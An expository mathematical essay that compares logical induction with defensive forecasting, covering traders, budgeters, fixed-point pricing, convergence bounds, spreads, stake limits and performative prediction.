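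The counterexample of Dawid and Oakes has a version in logic. Let $\chi$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi$ on day $n$ is below 0.5". This sentence is true if the price is 0.4 and false if it is 0.6. A trader who could buy below 0.5 and sell otherwise would profit at any price. The truth of $\chi$ depends on its own price without anyone choosing the outcome. In the forecasting game, the counterexample needed a Reality who reacted to the forecast, and one could object that the weather does not do this. Since the traders have to use ramps, the market can learn to price sentences like $\chi$ very close to 0.5.

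A trader may run up unlimited losses, so a part of the algorithm called the *budgeter* gives him a budget of $b$ and shrinks any order that could make him lose more than that. Suppose his budget is 5 and he has lost 3 so far in some plausible world, which leaves him 2. If today's order would lose 8 in that world, the budgeter multiplies the whole order by 1/4. If plausible worlds require different multipliers, it uses the smallest. It doesn't change the orders of a trader who never comes close to losing $b$.

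The *trading firm* combines the traders. The algorithm lists them all by pairing programs with time limits, and trader $k$ joins the firm on day $k$. Nobody knows in advance how much he might lose, so the firm hires a copy of him with every budget $b = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and multiplies that copy's orders by $2^{-k-b}$. The most the firm can lose is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty\sum_{b=1}^\infty 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2.$$

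If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the copy of that trader with a large enough budget. The firm receives a fixed share of that copy's unlimited gains and loses at most 2 on all the others, so it also exploits the market.

Finally, the *market maker* sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. It relies on the same fixed-point argument as a forecaster who faces several outcomes. The argument uses a map that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. At a fixed point of this map, the firm buys only shares priced at 1 and sells only shares priced at 0.

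The exact fixed point may not consist of fractions, so the market maker tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, whichever sentences are true. These gains add up to less than 1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it exploits the market.

The limit of $2^{-n}$ holds in every world, including worlds that make both $\varphi$ and "not $\varphi$" true, so the market maker needs no logic. Logic affects the prices through the budgeter, which checks only plausible worlds, and through traders who profit when the prices violate logical rules.

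Most parts of the construction have a counterpart in defensive forecasting.

| Logical induction | Defensive forecasting |
|---|---|
| Price of a sentence | Forecaster's probability |
| Trader | Betting strategy for Skeptic |
| Expressible features | Continuous stake function |
| Budgeter | Rule against bankruptcy |
| Trading firm | Weighted mixture of tests |
| Market maker | Search for a root or fixed point |
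| Gain of at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$ | Tolerance of $\varepsilon/2^n$ on round $n$ |
| Deductive process | Reality's announcement of outcomes |
| Range of values over plausible worlds | Skeptic's capital |

Defensive forecasting is eleven years older than logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues do not mention it in their survey of related work. They describe their results as an extension of the prediction market of Beygelzimer and colleagues, in which Kelly betting yields Bayes' rule. Vanessa Kosoy, who has generalised the construction, regards defensive forecasting as a historical precursor of logical induction.

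### A trader who enforces coherence

Suppose the market prices a sentence at $a$ and its negation at $b$. A trader buys $1-a-b$ shares of each. In every plausible world exactly one of the two is true, so each pair of shares is worth 1. He pays $(1-a-b)(a+b)$ and his shares are worth $1-a-b$, which leaves him with a gain of

$$(1-a-b) - (1-a-b)(a+b) = (1-a-b)^2.$$

At prices of 0.3 and 0.5, he buys 0.2 shares of each for 0.16 and gains 0.04. At 0.5 and 0.7, his order is −0.2, so he sells 0.2 shares of each for 0.24, owes 0.2, and again gains 0.04. He makes a profit unless the prices add up to 1. He does not need to know what the sentence means or whether it is true.

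If he were the only trader, any pair of prices that add up to 1 would be safe. But applying the market maker's map repeatedly doesn't always lead to such a pair. For example, the map takes 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.7, then back to 0.3 and 0.5, and so on forever. The market maker has to search for the prices instead.

Within the firm, this trader has only a small share, so the market may misprice the pair for some time. We can work out a limit. The firm's total gain stays below 1, and the other traders lose at most 2, so the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can never be worth more than

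$$3 \times 2^{k+b}.$$

Our trader never loses, so a budget of 1 is enough. If he is number 10 on the list, his gains from day 10 on can't exceed $3 \times 2^{11} = 6{,}144$. He earns at least 0.01 on every day when the sum of the two prices differs from 1 by at least 0.1, so there can be at most 614,400 such days from then on, or nearly 1,700 years' worth. We can't tell from the bound when they will occur.

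The same bound applies if he moves to a new sentence every day. So the market comes to give a sentence and its negation prices that add up to nearly 1, even if it has never priced either before.

Other traders enforce other patterns. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but nobody can prove that it always does, and it takes longer and longer to run. Let sentence $n$ be the claim that the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. A trader waits until the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ is below 0.9, buys one share, holds it until the theorem prover has run the program and confirmed the sentence, and then starts again. He never risks more than 1, and he gains at least 0.1 each time, so the price can't be below 0.9 infinitely often. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ approaches 1, although the confirmation may come much later.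 Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

Logical inductors also have a counterpart to calibration. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, a logical inductor's price for "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10% as $n$ grows.

### How the two methods differ

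In the binary game, Skeptic's capital is all cash, because Reality announces the outcome at the end of each round. In logical induction, a trader may hold shares in a sentence that the theorem prover will never prove or refute. His wealth then has a range of possible values, and he exploits the market if that range is bounded below but not above.

Because these paper profits count, a logical inductor's price for a sentence that nobody can refute can't approach zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price was below 1/2, another when it was below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. He would never spend more than 1 and could accumulate as many shares as he liked. Since the sentence remains true in some plausible worlds, he would exploit the market, even if his shares never paid out.

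A logical inductor also prices the same sentence every day, whereas Forecaster gives one probability for each event, so a trader can sell shares he bought earlier. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, he could buy one share each time it was low and sell it when it was high. He would gain at least 0.2 each time without holding more than one share. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore converge. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the trader has to limit his holdings. If he bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, he would profit every time, but his risk would have no limit, so he would not count as exploiting the market.

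When yes-or-no events arrive one at a time, Forecaster only has to find a root on an interval. A logical inductor has to price many sentences together because traders compare them with one another, so the market maker has to solve a fixed-point problem, which is hard in general.

The guarantees also differ. Forecaster can prevent a known continuous strategy from making any gain from the first round onwards, and K29 limits his errors after any given number of rounds. The logical induction criterion only rules out unlimited gains over infinite time.

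### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for their algorithm's running time. They call the running time underspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries out the fractions. They also say that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds".

Even if the firm trades in only 20 sentences, a market maker that tries every multiple of 0.01 for each price has $101^{20}$ possible lists of prices to search, or about $10^{40}$. Checking one list is fairly easy, because the firm's best world is the one that makes true exactly the sentences it is buying. The budgeter can't use this shortcut, because it may consider only plausible worlds. Finding the worst plausible world for a trader can be as hard as deciding whether a set of logical conditions has a solution, a problem with no known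 efficient method.

A faster computer would not remove the uncertainty about convergence. Suppose we had a program that named a deadline for any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99. If the sentence is provable, its price must stay above that level after the deadline. We could then find out whether a sentence $\varphi$ is provable by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of $\varphi$.
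2. Look for a level, and a day after the deadline for that level, on which the price of $\varphi$ is not above it.

If $\varphi$ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If it isn't, the price approaches a number below 1, for the same reason that the price of an irrefutable sentence can't approach zero, so the second search succeeds. Together, the searches would decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, which no algorithm can do. So no logical inductor has a computable bound on how long it takes to recognise theorems.

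### Leaving logic out

The construction also works for other subjects. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the basic sentences could describe the bits of a webcam image, and the market would then learn to predict patterns in the image. Kosoy's version uses measure theory and leaves out logic and computation.

Let $X$ be the set of possible worlds, which must be a compact space. The market announces a probability distribution $\mu$ on $X$ each day, and a shrinking sequence of closed sets $X_0 \supseteq X_1 \supseteq \cdots$ takes the place of the deductive process. A trader chooses a portfolio that is worth $\tau(\mu, x)$ in world $x$ and depends continuously on $\mu$. He pays its expected value under $\mu$. The market maker needs a distribution for which

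$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\tau(\mu,x)] = \max_{x}\tau(\mu,x).$$

The trader then pays the most his portfolio could be worth, so he can't gain in any world. This result also follows from Takemura's lemma. If we define Skeptic's gain as $F(x,\mu) = \tau(\mu,x) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[\tau]$, its expected value under $\mu$ is zero, so the lemma gives a distribution for which $F$ is never positive. Kosoy proves the result with a different fixed-point theorem.

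In this setting, the two theories differ mainly in the choice of $X$. For logical induction, each point of $X$ is a way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the meanings of "not", "and" and "or". For the binary game, each point is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and $X_n$ contains the sequences that begin with the first $n$ outcomes.

Kosoy has used the same approach for *incomplete models*, which describe only some features of the world. An example is the hypothesis that every odd-numbered outcome is a one, which leaves the even-numbered outcomes unspecified. A Bayesian would have to add probabilities for the even-numbered outcomes before using this hypothesis, but a bettor can ignore those rounds. On each odd-numbered round he buys $1-p$ tickets at the price $p$, and if the hypothesis is true he gains $(1-p)^2$. If Forecaster keeps the bettor's total gain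 below 10, there can be at most 1,000 odd-numbered rounds with a forecast of 0.9 or less. Forecaster thus learns to predict the odd-numbered outcomes, even if no program could predict the even-numbered ones.

### Is the criterion strong enough?

Critics object that the criterion does not restrict the prices on any particular day. Suppose a market prices every sentence at 1 for the first billion days and then switches to the prices of Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. It is still a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount in those billion days. Now suppose the trading firm in the algorithm stops adding traders after number $10^{100}$. The proof no longer covers all efficiently computable traders, but the prices stay the same for the first $10^{100}$ days. We therefore can't infer anything about an algorithm's prices within our lifetimes from whether it satisfies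 the criterion.

Defenders can reply that no forecasting rule can hold all bettors to a single limit, as we saw with mixtures of tests. One can reasonably ask only for a limit that depends on the trader, and the algorithm provides a limit of $3 \times 2^{k+b}$.

This reply is a better defense of the algorithm than of the criterion, which includes no such limit. The limit also depends heavily on a trader's place in the list. The proof allows any order, but the limit for trader number 1,000 is above $10^{301}$. The algorithm would do better with weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ instead of $2^{-k}$, and the proof would still work. The limit would then be $3 \times 2^b \times k(k+1)$, and the maximum number of days on which our coherence trader finds a discrepancy of 0.1 would fall from 614,400 to 66,000. Listing short programs first would help if simple patterns matter most.

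A stranger objection is that perfect prices fail the test. A logical inductor's price for every false equation approaches zero over time. Suppose a market charged zero for all of them from the start. On day $n$, a trader picks a false equation more than $n$ characters long, such as a long row of ones set equal to a row with one more, and buys $n$ shares for nothing. If the theorem prover has published only theorems with proofs of up to $n$ characters, none of them can contain the equation. The equation is therefore true in some plausible world, where the shares are worth $n$. The trader never risks anything and his possible wealth has no limit, so he exploits the market even though every equation he bought is false.

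His profits disappear as soon as the proofs arrive, which suggests that the definition is too broad in what it counts as a profit. We could exclude him by counting only worlds that no later proof will rule out. But one can also defend the definition as a penalty for confidence that the available proofs don't yet justify. The penalty is strict. Even a price of $1/n^3$ for the equation on day $n$ would be too low, because all the trader's purchases together would cost him less than 1.65.

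The criterion also applies to one deductive process at a time. A programmer who knew in advance which theorems a process would output could try to design a market around them. The market might satisfy the criterion for that process and fail for others, and its success would come from the programmer's knowledge rather than from learning. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues avoids this problem because it takes any deductive process as input and satisfies the criterion for it. A better definition of a logical inductor might therefore require a single algorithm to satisfy the criterion for every process.

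Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. We can't direct it to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". For an efficient version, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) suggest choosing a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, and using a standard method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. They leave open whether this would work. Fast traders would make each order quick to compute, but if the orders link many sentences, the market maker still has to find something close to a fixed point every day.

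## Does it protect a forecaster from real exploiters?

Suppose Forecaster is a bookmaker who has to publish odds and wants to avoid losing money to clever customers. The theory offers him a practical method:

1. List the betting strategies that his customers are likely to use.
2. Give each strategy a share of an imaginary capital.
3. Before each event, work out the combined stake of all the strategies at every possible price, and announce a price at which their total capital cannot grow.

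If the strategies on Forecaster's list are continuous, a strategy with share $w$ can never multiply its money by more than $1/w$. In that sense, no strategy on the list can exploit him.

Perdomo and Recht make the best case for defensive forecasting. They write, "If prediction is possible, good prediction is merely a matter of diligent bookkeeping." Forecaster needs no theory of where the outcomes come from, and his guarantees hold even if someone chooses the outcomes after seeing his forecasts.

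We can infer from the theorem how much real money Forecaster could lose, although the theorem doesn't state this. Suppose the list has 50 strategies with equal shares, and a single customer with 100 dollars follows one of them. He can end up with at most 5,000 dollars, so Forecaster can lose up to 4,900. The other 49 strategies lose whatever this customer wins, but they are imaginary, so Forecaster has to pay him. If all 50 strategies had real customers, and Forecaster knew how much each would bring, he could set the shares in proportion to their money and lose nothing overall.

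### Customers who see the price first

In the theorem, Forecaster sees Skeptic's stake as a function of the price before naming the price. Some markets work in this order. Many stock exchanges open the day with an auction in which traders submit orders such as "buy 100 shares at 20 dollars or less", and the exchange then picks a single price at which purchases and sales balance. Each order is a stake function that jumps at its limit price, and the exchange handles the jump by filling only part of the orders at that price.

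A bookmaker usually posts his price before the customer bets. This does him no harm if he knows the rule the customer follows, such as a trading program with published code, because he can calculate what it will bet at each price.

The forecaster also doesn't need to know the customer's exact rule if the stake is always the same function $f$ of the price and public information, and $f$ belongs to the family of functions that goes with the forecaster's kernel. The K29 bound on errors then also limits the customer's winnings. For example, if the customer trades at most one ticket a round, and his stake depends only on the price and never changes faster than the price does, he can gain at most $1.63\sqrt T$ in $T$ rounds, or 163 in 10,000 rounds.

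Protection against each rule on the list is not enough if the customer can switch rules whenever he likes. If the list contains only "always buy" and "always sell", for example, he can follow any of 1,024 sequences of purchases and sales over ten rounds, and any of more than a million over twenty. Forecaster could put every sequence on the list, but his bound would then double with every round.

Private information causes more trouble because Forecaster cannot defend against a strategy whose stake he cannot calculate. Vovk assumes in *Predictions as statements and decisions* that every player sees all the moves made so far. Suppose Forecaster takes bets on whether companies will meet their profit targets. Half of them do, but he has no way to tell which, so he says 50% every time. A customer who has seen the accounts buys one ticket on each company that will succeed and sells one on each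 that will fail. The customer gains 0.5 on every company, although the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and nobody can profit from them with public information alone.

### Spreads and stake limits

Real dealers protect themselves with a spread and stake limits. The binary game has neither, but we can infer from the bounds we already have what protection they would add.

Forecaster can charge a spread, as a dealer does, by selling tickets at $p+h$ and buying them at $p-h$. He then earns $h$ on each ticket he trades, and the insider's gain falls to $0.5-h$ per ticket. To stop the insider, Forecaster would have to buy at 0 and sell at 1, and then nobody else would trade. But a smaller spread can be enough for him to break even, because uninformed customers pay it too. If they trade 49 tickets for every one that the insider trades, $h = 0.01$ is enough, since Forecaster earns 0.49 from them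 and loses 0.49 to the insider.

A spread also improves the K29 guarantee. If the customer with the slowly changing stake trades $v$ tickets a round on average, his net gain is at most

$$1.63\sqrt{T} - hvT.$$

With $h = 0.01$ and $v = 0.5$, this limit rises to 133 after about 26,700 rounds and then falls. It becomes negative after about 106,700 rounds, so by then Forecaster is certain to have profited from this customer. A customer who seldom trades pays much less in spread. The bound does not rule out his winning 163 over 10,000 rounds by trading only 200 tickets, which would cost him 2 in spread.

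A spread alone is useless against a strategy that jumps at 0.5, because Skeptic gains at least 0.5 per ticket with Reality's help. It works well when combined with a secret draw. If Forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.495 and 0.505, Skeptic's expected gain is 0.005 per ticket, and $h = 0.005$ cancels it.

A stake limit slows the customers that Forecaster has failed to list. The Skeptic who copied Forecaster's program turned 1 into 82 million in 100 rounds because he kept reinvesting his winnings. If he can trade only one ticket a round, he wins at most 100 over the same 100 rounds. He still exploits Forecaster, since his gains grow without limit over time, but Forecaster has time to notice and change his method. The limit fails if one person can open many accounts.

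This protection makes Forecaster's prices less informative. If he buys at 0.3 and sells at 0.7, customers can't take much money from him, but they also can't learn much about the probability from his prices.

### How long should the list be?

A longer list takes more computing, and a shorter one leaves out more strategies that might beat Forecaster. To compare the two costs using invented figures, suppose he defends against all programs up to a certain length. Computing costs him 100 dollars a year for 20 bits, and this doubles with each added bit. With the 20-bit list, he expects to lose 10,000 dollars a year to strategies not on the list, and each added bit reduces this loss by a fifth.

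| Longest program | Computing | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| 22 bits | $400 | $6,400 | $6,800 |
| 24 bits | $1,600 | $4,096 | $5,696 |
| 26 bits | $6,400 | $2,621 | $9,021 |
| 30 bits | $102,400 | $1,074 | $103,474 |

Forecaster should stop at 24 bits and accept an expected loss of about 4,100 dollars a year. Even if ten times as much money were at risk, he should go no further than 26 bits. A stake limit could help him more. If halving the limit halves his losses, it saves as much as adding three bits to the list, which would multiply his computing bill by eight.

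Forecaster's opponents need much less computing power than he does. The 24-bit list contains about 34 million programs, and Forecaster has to run them all, while an opponent with a 25-bit program runs only that one. To profit, though, the opponent's program must also exploit a pattern in the outcomes that the forecasts don't account for. Finding one may be hard if the bets are about the weather, but it is easy if the opponent controls the outcomes. Forecaster should therefore refuse bets from people who can influence the event, just as sports leagues forbid players to bet on their own matches.

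The table assumes that the programs have nothing in common, so Forecaster must run each one separately. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives bounds for K29 that show how much a common structure helps. For $N$ arbitrary continuous tests with values between −1 and 1, the total error on each is at most $\sqrt{NT}$, and the time per round grows in proportion to $N$. Over 10,000 rounds, the average error is at most 0.1 with 100 tests, but with 10,000 tests the bound is 1, which is worthless. If the tests are instead linear functions of the background information and the forecast, with coefficients of limited size, the bound on the total error is $\sqrt{2T}$, which averages 0.014 per round over the same 10,000 rounds. Although there are infinitely many such functions, the time for each comparison with a past round grows only with the number of features.

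Forecaster may not need to evaluate the members of a class himself. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, start from a class of simple prediction rules and a learning algorithm for that class. Their forecaster, the Defensive Booster, uses only one such learner, whereas the earlier online methods they compare it with maintain many. On every sequence of outcomes, its squared error is competitive with that of the best combination of the simple rules. If its yes-or-no predictions keep being wrong, its record of mistakes gives a weighting of the rounds under which no rule in the class does much better than guessing.

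A bookmaker could treat this as a sign that he needs a richer class, instead of guessing his losses to outsiders, as in the table. This use is an inference from their abstract result. The learner also needs a way to search the class. A fast learner for arbitrary programs probably does not exist, because it could predict the output of encryption programs.

### Prices that contradict one another

Forecaster is protected only against the bets on his list. If he tests each question separately, his answers to different questions may contradict one another. Suppose he gives these probabilities every day, and half the days are windy:

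| | Forecast for rain in Paris | Actual frequency | Forecast for rain in both Paris and London | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy days | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Calm days | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Both sets of forecasts are calibrated. It rains in Paris on 30% of all days, and it rains in both cities on 40% of the days when the forecaster says 40%. But on windy days he says that rain in both cities is more likely than rain in Paris. On those days a customer can buy a Paris ticket for 0.3 and sell a ticket on both cities for 0.4. The customer keeps the 0.1 difference and cannot lose, because whenever he pays out on the ticket he sold, he collects on the Paris ticket.

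To prevent this, Forecaster can add a bettor who compares the two prices, like the trader who enforces coherence in logical induction. Or he can forecast the probability of every combination of outcomes and derive all his prices from those probabilities. Ten cities would require 1,024 probabilities a day. Both methods lead to the fixed-point problem, which *Defensive Generation* avoids by drawing the forecast at random.

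### Prices that change from day to day

A forecaster can also contradict himself over time, for example by changing his mind every day about the chance of rain on Sunday. A Bayesian usually updates his probabilities by conditioning. On Monday he has a probability for every possible course of the week's weather, and on Tuesday he keeps the courses that agree with Monday's weather and rescales their probabilities. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, argues that this is unrealistic for a weather forecaster, who also receives data from stations all over the world. The forecaster cannot list all such data in advance, and they may be a good reason to change his forecast for Sunday.

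Once we allow for such unseen information, coherence doesn't restrict how forecasts change. Vovk proves this for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, provided the forecasts never give anything a probability of zero. There is always a model in which someone with additional information would have made exactly those forecasts, and in which they had some chance of occurring. So no bettor can profit from the changes without risk.

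He can still make a large profit at a small risk. Suppose Forecaster puts the chance of rain on Sunday at 90% on Monday, 10% on Tuesday, 90% on Wednesday and 10% on Thursday. Skeptic starts with 1 and bets as follows:

- On Monday he sells 10 tickets at 0.9. The most he can lose is 1. On Tuesday he buys them back at 0.1 and has 9.
- He then spends all 9 on 90 tickets at 0.1. On Wednesday he sells them at 0.9 and has 81.
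- He sells another 810 tickets at 0.9. On Thursday he buys them back at 0.1 and has 729.

He has multiplied his money by 729 before anyone knows whether it will rain. Vovk's test works in this way, with Skeptic closing his bets at the next day's prices. For a single event, the rule is

$$K_n = K_{n-1} + s_n(p_{n+1}-p_n),$$

so the next price takes the place of the outcome until the event is settled. In the full version, Forecaster announces a probability for every possible sequence of future outcomes. Skeptic's gain then has two parts. One comes from betting on the next outcome, and the other from betting on the difference between the new forecast and the one that conditioning would have given. If Forecaster always conditions, the second part is zero, and it is enough to test his forecasts one day ahead.

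Vovk uses this game to test forecasts, but the proof of the continuous theorem also provides a defence, which is an inference from the two results together. If Forecaster chooses $p_n$ against a known continuous strategy $S_n$ just as he does in the binary game, then

$$S_n(p_n)(p_{n+1}-p_n) \le 0$$

for every later price between 0 and 1. So Forecaster can defeat a known strategy that trades on his changes of mind, but he has to put it on his list. If he defends only against tests of his forecasts for the next day, nothing stops his long-range forecasts from swinging back and forth.

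Long-range forecasts also take a lot of work, because a full forecast for 30 days of rain or no rain requires more than a billion probabilities. Vovk therefore limits Forecaster to a fixed number of days ahead. A one-week forecast requires only 127 probabilities.

### Safe prices and good choices

An opponent can exploit a person without using that person's probabilities. Suppose a man prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one he prefers. Starting with a plum, he pays for a pear, then an apple, then a plum. He has the same fruit as before and is three cents poorer, and a dealer can repeat this as often as he likes. Philosophers call this a money pump. Better forecasts would not help the man, because the swaps involve no uncertainty and the fault lies in his preferences.

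For someone with sensible preferences, good forecasts do help. Suppose a decision maker faces $N$ decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcomes of the next $K$ days. She always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss according to Forecaster. Vovk shows that she can compare herself with anyone who makes different decisions using the same information. For any small $\epsilon$, either her total loss exceeds his by less than

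$$2\sqrt{KN\ln(1/\epsilon)},$$

or Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies his capital by at least $1/\epsilon$, which would discredit the forecasts. With 10,000 decisions, a one-week horizon and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the margin is 1,136, or about 0.11 per decision. If each loss depends only on the next day, it is 0.04.

The guarantee weakens as decisions depend on more distant events. Suppose she has to guess every day whether it will rain on the last day of the year, and the chance is always 40%. Her best guess is "no", but there is a 40% chance that it will rain and she will have been wrong every day. Someone who always guessed "yes" would then have no losses, even though the forecasts were correct.

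### When the forecast changes the outcome

Vovk's comparison assumes that her decisions do not affect the outcomes or the forecasts. Many social forecasts do affect outcomes. A forecast of an easy victory may keep voters at home, and a warning about an epidemic may prevent it. According to Perdomo, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence events and still be calibrated, but did not explain how to find such forecasts efficiently.

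Perdomo uses K29 to find them. Forecaster picks one of his past rules at random for each new person, as he does with ordinary statistical data, but here each past forecast had its effect before he observed the outcome. With 100 continuous tests and a million past cases, there is a 99% probability that the average error is at most 0.022 on every test. The tests have to be continuous, but people may react to the forecast as abruptly as they like. For example, a school can give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold. The method works because K29 allows Reality to see the forecast before she chooses the outcome, and a school is a much less hostile opponent.

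Protection against continuous tests therefore survives when forecasts influence outcomes. But Perdomo also shows that the resulting forecasts can be very poor. In his example, the true probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single number is correct. Forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number slightly above it, and no continuous test will detect a noticeable fault. His average squared error is then about 0.25. If he always forecast 0 instead, the event would happen 1% of the time, and his average squared error would be 0.01.

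Perdomo describes the coin-toss forecasts as *performatively stable*, meaning no other forecast would have done better on the outcomes they produced. They are not *performatively optimal*, because other forecasts would have produced outcomes that were easier to predict, and in this example they are close to the worst possible choice.

Perdomo does not discuss betting here, but a bettor would rank these forecasts the other way round. If the price is always 0, tickets are free and 1% of them pay, so anyone can make money without risk. Against the coin toss, a bettor with a continuous strategy gains almost nothing. Forecaster therefore has to choose between being accurate and being safe. A spread of $h = 0.01$ resolves the conflict, because the true probability is always exactly 0.01 away from the forecast, so no bet has a positive expected gain at any price. Forecaster can then say 0 or 1 with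 equal accuracy and safety. His choice should depend on what he is forecasting, with 0 for a disease and 1 for graduation.

In other cases, Forecaster can remove the influence by making his forecasts conditional. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers a government that takes measures against an epidemic if the forecast is above 50%. The measures always work, and without them there is always an outbreak, so every forecast is wrong. But Forecaster can correctly say that there will be an outbreak without the measures and none with them. The government then chooses the action with the better forecast, and the outcome matches his forecast for that action.

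Bettors can check only half of such a forecast, because nobody learns what would have happened under the action not taken. Any bets on that outcome have to be called off, so Forecaster could be completely wrong about it without losing any money.

Vovk raised this difficulty in 2006. He restricts the usual guarantees to "small" decision makers, whose choices do not affect what happens later, and says that ideal forecasts are "not sufficient in big decision making". To make his abstract example concrete, suppose a café owner believes that nobody wants coffee on Sundays. Staying closed costs him 1 in rent, and opening to an empty room would cost him 2, so he stays closed and no customers come. His forecast is right every week, so no bettor can profit from it, but he loses 1 each time. If he opened, customers would come and he would lose nothing.

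Vovk's remedy is for Skeptic to test a theory in the real world, not just with imaginary capital, even if this means choosing an action that looks wrong under the theory. The café owner could open on one Sunday in twenty. He loses an average of 0.05 a week if his belief is correct, and if it is wrong he finds out the first time he opens.
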